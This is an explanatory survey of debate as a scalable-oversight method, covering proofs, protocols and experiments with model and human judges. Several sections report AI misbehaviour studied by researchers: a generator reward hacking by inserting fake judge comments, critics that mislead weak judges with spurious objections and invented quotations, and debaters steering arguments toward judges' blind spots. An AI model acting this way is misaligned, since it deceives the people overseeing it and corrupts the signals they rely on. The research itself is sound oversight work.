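Letting the outside result overrule the panel avoids the problem, whereas adding it as an eighth vote can at most turn a 4–3 verdict into a tie. But a program that lets the result overrule the panel needs a rule for when to trust the check. In Shu's tests, overruling only close verdicts before the debate made no mistakes and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Overruling verdicts after the debate, whatever the margin, was right only a third of the time.

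A reliable check that is practical to run on every answer should decide the matter, before or after the debate. In the hall example, using a calculator's answer of 126 only to replace one vote would be useless, because it would leave three votes for 111, three for 42 and one for 126, the right answer.

### Reporting the disagreement

A program can also pass the disagreement on to a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate ten-option exam questions for four rounds and give a probability for every option. The program averages the three agents' probabilities and keeps every option above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using questions with known answers, so that it keeps the right answer about 95% of the time. The program acts on the result if one option remains and sends the shortlist to a person if several do.

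For new questions of the same kind, the shortlist should include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The rate may be lower among shortlists with only one option, and the guarantee no longer holds if the program ends each debate as soon as only one option remains.

The agents unanimously chose the right answer on 3,434 of 4,158 test questions and a wrong answer on 586. The method produced a shortlist of several options for 81.9% of these wrong answers, but also for 31.9% of the right ones, so a person would have to review about 1,575 unanimous answers. About 4% of the remaining unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

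These totals combine subjects with very different results. In law, the cutoff was so low that even an option with an average probability of 0.3% stayed on the list. The list contained 6.9 of the ten options on average, and nearly every law question would have gone to a person. In maths, the method flagged only four of the 35 unanimous errors.

A simpler rule is to request review whenever the top answer's average probability is below 95%. This did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the right answers. The shortlist's main advantage is that it gives the reviewer specific alternatives, but those may all be wrong. A reviewer who received only "111 or 42" from the seven agents in the hall example would still have to work out the correct answer, 126.

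## Why opposed debaters might bring out the truth

A vote or a veto works best when every agent is trying to be right. In judged debate, each agent is trying to win, so debate only helps if telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues first argued that it is. Later theorists have mostly worked on one weak point in their argument.

### The game and its premises

Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. Neither agent has an assigned side, and both may give the same answer.

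The argument that honesty wins this game needs four premises:

1. The debaters are equally able, for instance because they are copies of one model.
2. Their goals are opposed, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.
3. The judge can settle one small step correctly, even if the whole question is far too hard.
4. It is harder to defend a lie than to expose it.

If all four hold, a false answer loses to an opponent who exposes it, and agents trained to win will learn to give true answers. The debates are only needed during training, and afterwards users can just ask a trained agent for its answer.

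The fourth premise is the least obvious. Irving and colleagues support it by pointing out that a debate follows a single line of argument. In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long a passport takes, without comparing beaches or weather. One sound objection is enough to defeat an argument, however many other points it contains.

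Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues note that agents might become honest, forget how to answer lies, and then start losing to liars.

### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible.

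A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one agent may submit a proof, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. A second agent extends the range further. Let $H$ be the judge, $q$ the question, $x$ Alice's statement and $y$ Bob's reply. Alice can win if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

which means that there is some statement she can make that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the judge decide harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in *PSPACE*. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed an exponential amount of time. Working out who wins a game of Go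 with a limit on the number of moves is one example.

The theorem assumes optimal play, so the debaters need unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. If the analogy holds for real models, the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, would limit what people can supervise.

### A false claim, split until the judge can check it

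One of their examples is counting primes, shown here with a small range. There are 172 primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and state how many primes each half contains, and the two counts must add up to 173. Bob then picks one half for her to split again.

| Range | Alice's claim | True number | Bob's choice |
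|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 | – |
| 0 to 511 | 97 | 97 | |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 | Split this half |
| 512 to 767 | 38 | 38 | |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 | Split this half |

Because Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, though she can choose which. After ten splits she is left claiming that a single number, say 1,001, is prime. The judge finds that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and rules for Bob. The judge has checked ten additions and one number instead of 1,024 numbers. If Alice had said 172 and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

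The number of steps saved grows quickly with the range of numbers. For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 splits, while testing each number would take about 10³⁰ checks.

To pick the false half, however, Bob has to know how many primes each half really contains. A debater with unlimited computing power can work that out, but a real one may know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

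### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and it is the main objection to the original proposal.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 steps all being true, and exactly one is false. Bob has seen many similar problems and knows the claim is false, but neither debater knows which step is false. If Bob challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100, and Alice will win. If he admits that he doesn't know where the flaw is, he can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being false.

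Suppose one of the argument's 100 steps is false, and Bob honestly says that there must be a flaw somewhere but he can't find it. To the judge, this looks almost the same as a case where all 100 steps are true and Bob is lying. The judge would have to check 95 of the steps to have a 95% chance of catching the error, and there would then be little point in holding a debate.

Equal ability doesn't solve the problem, because Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, she picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts the claim, argues that her answer follows from it, and repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, several of her premises will probably be false, but each will look like something an honest debater might say.

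Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has published. In a slightly tidied version, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none from $X$ up to its square root. The opponent can prove that the number isn't prime, so one of those two statements about its factors must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one was false could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. They don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. The honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.

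An honest Alice with a long argument could win if she convinced the judge that Bob would have found any real flaw in it. But her reasons for believing this may come from experience, and she may be unable to lay them out step by step. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something even when they can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified in full. This reduces the theorem's class of problems from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers can verify a single written proof.

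### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the example with 100 steps, Bob checks each one and shows the judge the false one.

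The protocol is *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. People answer the same number of questions however long the argument is. The debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately, because otherwise Bob couldn't tell which steps a person would reject.

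People don't always agree, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

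Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number $K$, which limits how far they can shift the final result. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most $K$ points. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol as written requires millions of judgements of the disputed step, so the result shows how the number of judgements grows but doesn't make that number practical.

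The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything out. If she had written a computer program, she would have to document every part of it well enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. The original proposal was attractive because debaters could examine a small part of an argument far too long to write down, and this protocol doesn't allow that.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

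Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the splitting and change Bob's job. They first released this protocol in 2025. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

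Bob can now win without finding the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong. In the example with 100 steps and one hidden error, he can give every step a 99% chance of being true. To beat him, Alice would have to know which figure was wrong and in which direction, so Bob wins if neither debater can locate the flaw.

But Bob can do the same when all 100 steps are true, giving each a 99% chance. Alice then knows that every figure should be 100%, but an error of one percentage point is too small to establish through human judgements. Together, these errors are still enough to defeat her conclusion, because if the steps are independent, 99% for each leaves only a 37% chance that all 100 hold.

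Alice's argument fails here because it isn't *stable*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly affect whether its conclusion is true. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is unstable. A claim that needs support from most of 99 published papers, and has it from 66, is much more stable, because a few mistaken papers wouldn't change the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover wins against any estimator if she can split a true claim, in a stable way, into parts that can be solved. An honest estimator, using a comparable amount of computation, wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. Without stability, the judge may therefore reject true claims but is still protected from false ones. The prover needs only one stable argument, so she can look for another if her first is unstable.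 Some true claims, though, may have no stable argument that a debater could feasibly find.

The main theorem in the first release contained an error because it defined stability using the probability of each part given the others. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each part on its own.

Other debate protocols probably need stability too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, predicts that most protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments will need it.

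### A guarantee for each question

The estimator's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a false claim could still get through on some of them. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, so an estimator trained against one prover may not work against another. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both limitations for the same class of problems.

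In their protocol, Alice splits her claim and says which parts are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case she loses at once, or choose a part for her to split again. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the part that remains.

Bob picks among Alice's claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know where her errors are. Suppose she claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and points to 66 that she says do. If the claim about most papers is false, at most 49 support the assumption, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of her errors at least a quarter of the time, and ten picks will include at least one error about 95% of the time.

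If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn her claim, and checking one paper at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. The chain of 100 steps fails in the same way, so this protocol doesn't solve that problem.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number $\rho$, defined so that Bob's chance of picking a false part is at least $1/\rho$. For the claim about 66 papers, $\rho$ is about four. Over $d$ levels of splitting, his chance of picking a false part every time is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. Searching every branch, with 99 parts at each level, would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims.

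Honest play is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Bob catches a false claim with high probability on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement as a *black box*, with no information about how people reach their answers. Handling less stable arguments will therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

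All these guarantees concern the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that many different arguments may lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can still influence what else the judge comes to believe.

### How much the judge has to read

A debate too long for anyone to read in full could still be practical if the judge needed to read only a little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the transcript and the original input combined, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

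Their method again has Alice write out a calculation and Bob point to one step. Suppose the calculation consists of $s$ elementary operations, each with two inputs. The judge reads the address of the step Bob chose, which takes about $\log_2 s$ bits, then reads that step's two inputs and its output. The total is

$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

For a calculation of 128 operations, that is ten bits. For a million operations, it is about 23.

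The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. If deciding who won requires a long calculation, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that for essentially every problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also prove that the judge can't get by with many fewer. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. They describe 20 as roughly what such an input requires in general, but their formula gives more for harder problems. If the number of operations needed to check the debate were the cube of the input's length, the judge would need about 63 bits.

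These numbers are very small, but the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments arise because real debaters don't have it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

### When the judge is wrong

Reading just a few bits is safe only if the judge gets the final step right. Suppose that in the debate about primes the judge wrongly believes 1,001 is prime. A judge who checked numbers at random would seldom make this mistake, because it affects only one number in 1,024. But Alice chooses where to put her extra prime, so if she knows about the mistake, she can put it at 1,001. Every false half that Bob picks then leads towards 1,001, where the judge rules for Alice, so this rare mistake can decide every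 debate.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry in 2018, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates. Rhetoric designed to exploit biases moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

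Random errors matter less than systematic ones. According to the safety case sketch, random errors should average out over many training debates because they don't consistently favor lies over the truth. Systematic errors don't average out, and the sketch leaves open how rare they would have to be.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Like panels of models, juries help when their members' errors are largely independent, but they can make matters worse when most members share a bias.

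Another reply is to build the judge's fallibility into the protocol. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. It lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, change some of the judge's answers. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of judgements being right. This resembles stability and has a similar drawback, since Alice may lose with a true claim that depends on a few crucial judgements. It also relies on errors being rare among the questions that come up, which only experiments with people can establish.

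## What a critic adds for a weaker judge

Experiments can't give debaters the unlimited computing power that many of the proofs assume, or guarantee that a judge will get the last step right. Researchers instead test whether a judge who knows less than the debaters, or reasons less well, reaches better verdicts when someone argues against the answer. So far, the results have depended heavily on what the judge lacks.

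### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates between people in 2022, but these did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. Debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

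*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clearly positive result with model debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text. Model judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

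Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the consultants' extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. This is good evidence that opposed goals reduce errors, at least when debaters can support their claims with verified quotes, and Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases. Without the check on quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out.

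The judges' mistakes suggest that an opponent who has read the story can help by quoting passages the judge would otherwise miss. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotes. After a consultancy, it was usually because the judge had failed to get the key passages out of the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a similar problem in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, where many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

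In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge who already has all the evidence, using nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate beat answering without the text for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did even better when it read the text itself.

On tasks such as maths and logic, where no information was withheld from the judge, debate improved little on letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but the consultants had to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

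Kenton and colleagues also had the agent defend the answer it would have chosen itself. With no opponent, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Suppose an agent is right on 84 questions out of 100, which was its rate on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden. If an opponent makes the judge 5 points less accurate on those 84 and 25 points more accurate on the other 16, the judge loses about four correct verdicts and gains four. Overall accuracy stays about the same, but the judge approves fewer wrong answers, which matters if those approvals become rewards in training.

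### A critic for answers the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge can see both the problem and the proposed solution. They compared open consultancy with the proposer and critic protocol described earlier, in which the critic is free to agree. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and criticised solutions and a weaker one judged them. Three pairings used 976 programming problems, and two used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule behind a pattern of coloured grids. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on competition maths.

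They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because a judge can get high accuracy just by approving everything. The F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that were right and the share of incorrect solutions the judge caught. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "correct" verdicts. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8%.

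| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence (consultancy) | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
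| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five code and puzzle pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models on code fell to about 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved.

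In the maths results for gpt-oss, the judge did just as well with only the solution as it did with debate. Elasky and colleagues count these results as another success because debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but in consultancy the proposer's defence had made the judge accept solutions too readily. Leaving out the defence would have fixed this with less compute than adding a critic. Compared with the solution alone, a critic clearly helped on four of the eight pairings.

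Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. On code and puzzles, both conditions held for the three pairings that gained, and neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Those two judges also checked less when they had a critic. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

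The evidence that the critic must know more than the judge is fairly strong, though it comes from only five pairings. The evidence about checking is weaker. The two conditions held or failed together every time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The review of how often judges checked also covered only correct verdicts, and a judge could check carefully in those cases but still be misled by the critic in others.

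The later results suggest that the judge defers to the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. That was the largest drop of the three pairings examined, even though this pairing had gained the most on code. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" the critic. On the three successful pairings for code and puzzles, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's. If the judge is mostly repeating the critic's verdict, a developer who trusts the critic could use that verdict without the judge.

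A developer who doesn't trust the critic learns little from this experiment, because the critic gained nothing by misleading the judge. Elasky and colleagues agree that their set-up isn't adversarial. The results show the value of a second opinion from a better-informed model, which is closer to peer debate than to a contest.

### Training with the judge's verdict as the reward

The original proposal was to train models through debate, but most experiments only prompt existing models to argue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts serve as the rewards. *Reward hacking* means learning to get high rewards without doing the task well.

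One model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, was trained as both generator and critic. The generator solved a maths problem, and the critic argued against the solution. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1 - r$. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training and was not given the right answers.

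Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the generator against the same judge without a critic, and with training it on the true answers. The generator's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate training, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate training therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

A lead of 2.1 points is small. The debate figure pools four runs with different settings, the figure without a critic pools three, and the one for true answers comes from a single run. The results after the peak matter more. Accuracy stayed level with a critic, but without one it fell as training went on, even though the rewards kept rising. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its peak is much safer to use.

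To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $b$ the right answers it rejects, $c$ the wrong answers it accepts and $d$ the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

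Suppose a generator gets 70 problems out of 100 right, and the judge accepts 63 of those answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.69. Later the generator still gets 70 right, but it has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. This is reward hacking, because the share of accepted answers has risen from 69% to 92% with no improvement in the maths, while the coefficient has dropped to 0.29.

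In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The generator with no critic had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't learn this trick, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

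This is the best evidence that opposed goals can reduce errors when the judge can see all the relevant information. It comes from maths problems with a definite answer, and Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the judge remained reliable. Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak performance, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions.

### Critics that win by misleading the judge

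With this reward, the critic is also rewarded when the judge rejects a right answer. In early runs with no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The published runs penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

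Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a misled judge unless something restrains the debaters. A word limit is a crude restraint, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Even with the limit, the critic was not fully honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it had, because it got no reward for doing so. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to announce catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept some of this because they keep only the generator's first answer after training, so users never see the critic or its arguments.

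Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that also trained a generator and a critic on maths with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, so there was less for either side to learn. The two experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, so it is hard to say what protected the judge in one and not in the other.

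Oddly, the generator in the concurrent experiment still became more accurate. That would make sense if training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. A judge that accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones performs badly, but it still rewards right solutions more often. Training goes wrong when the judge's mistakes favour wrong solutions. A critic that makes the judge harsher on all solutions alike does less damage, although it weakens the training signal.

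It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pairing of a solution with one of its critiques. The group imitated a generator trained to get high scores from the judge by picking the highest-scoring of ten or twenty solutions, and imitated a trained critic by picking the most damaging critiques.

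On programming problems and formal proofs, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique largely fixed this, and picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable further difference. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic.

The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, where a generator has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

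A critic can also identify the right answer but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions using the true answers, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A weaker judge therefore won't necessarily benefit from a more capable critic.

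### When a rebuttal is worth the extra call

In most of these experiments, a longer exchange didn't help. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, judges did no better with three turns than with one. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings for code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of solutions.

Rebuttals helped in one part of the training experiment, where Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training with a critique worked better than training without one, and letting the generator answer the critique worked better still. The rebuttal brought accuracy almost up to the level of the normal judge without a rebuttal. Rebuttals had shown no advantage with the normal judge in preliminary runs.

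The difference probably depends on how often critics make false accusations and whether the judge can spot them. Elasky and colleagues' critics gained nothing by objecting to good solutions, and most of their mistakes were approvals of bad ones, which a proposer has no reason to dispute. The critics facing the weakened judge made up quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. That judge had no room to work through the maths, so it needed the generator to point this out. The generator's replies contained capitals and accusations of their own, but the judge focused more on the mathematical details when it had these replies.

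A rebuttal can also help a wrong answer win. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and on puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, but on formal proofs it made the proposer win more often and be right less often.

### People and models as judges

The theory is mainly about human judges, but models do most of the judging in these experiments because they cost less. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with nothing hidden from the judge. The human part of the study had 507 participants across five experiments. Each participant chose between two claims before and after the exchange, and Carro and colleagues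 balanced the groups so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant, as is the fall for Gemma. The other changes could be due to chance. People gained the most, but every model except Gemma was still far more accurate than they were.

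The human result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates on their own, and that 15 more of them were right afterwards than before. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final gap of about nine points between two groups of this size could easily be chance. Accuracy also rose, from 52.0% to 63.0%, among another group of people who read debates before discussing them with others, though that increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

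Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so they could learn little from a debate, and a well-argued false claim could still mislead them. The participants knew little about the topics, so their position was closer to that of Khan and colleagues' judges, who couldn't read the story.

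To test how debate affects models that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic and others to hold a true one. Debate raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4's didn't improve. Carro and colleagues told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect which instruction each model gave more weight.

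A judge also needs enough ability to follow the argument. Gemma 3 4B fell to about the level of guessing, and Elasky and colleagues found that their weakest judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check a claim. Training may also matter. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models are used to answering questions directly and get little practice at judging debates, which could explain why an argument sometimes makes their judgments less accurate.

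Human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, as they were on about two-thirds of the questions. Among Carro and colleagues' participants who read debates, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Combining several people's verdicts also helped. Carro and colleagues grouped participants' answers after the fact and took votes weighted by confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any human condition. The weighting contributed little, as accuracy under a plain majority vote rose by the same 19.4 points, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people talk to one another after the debate brought no further gain.

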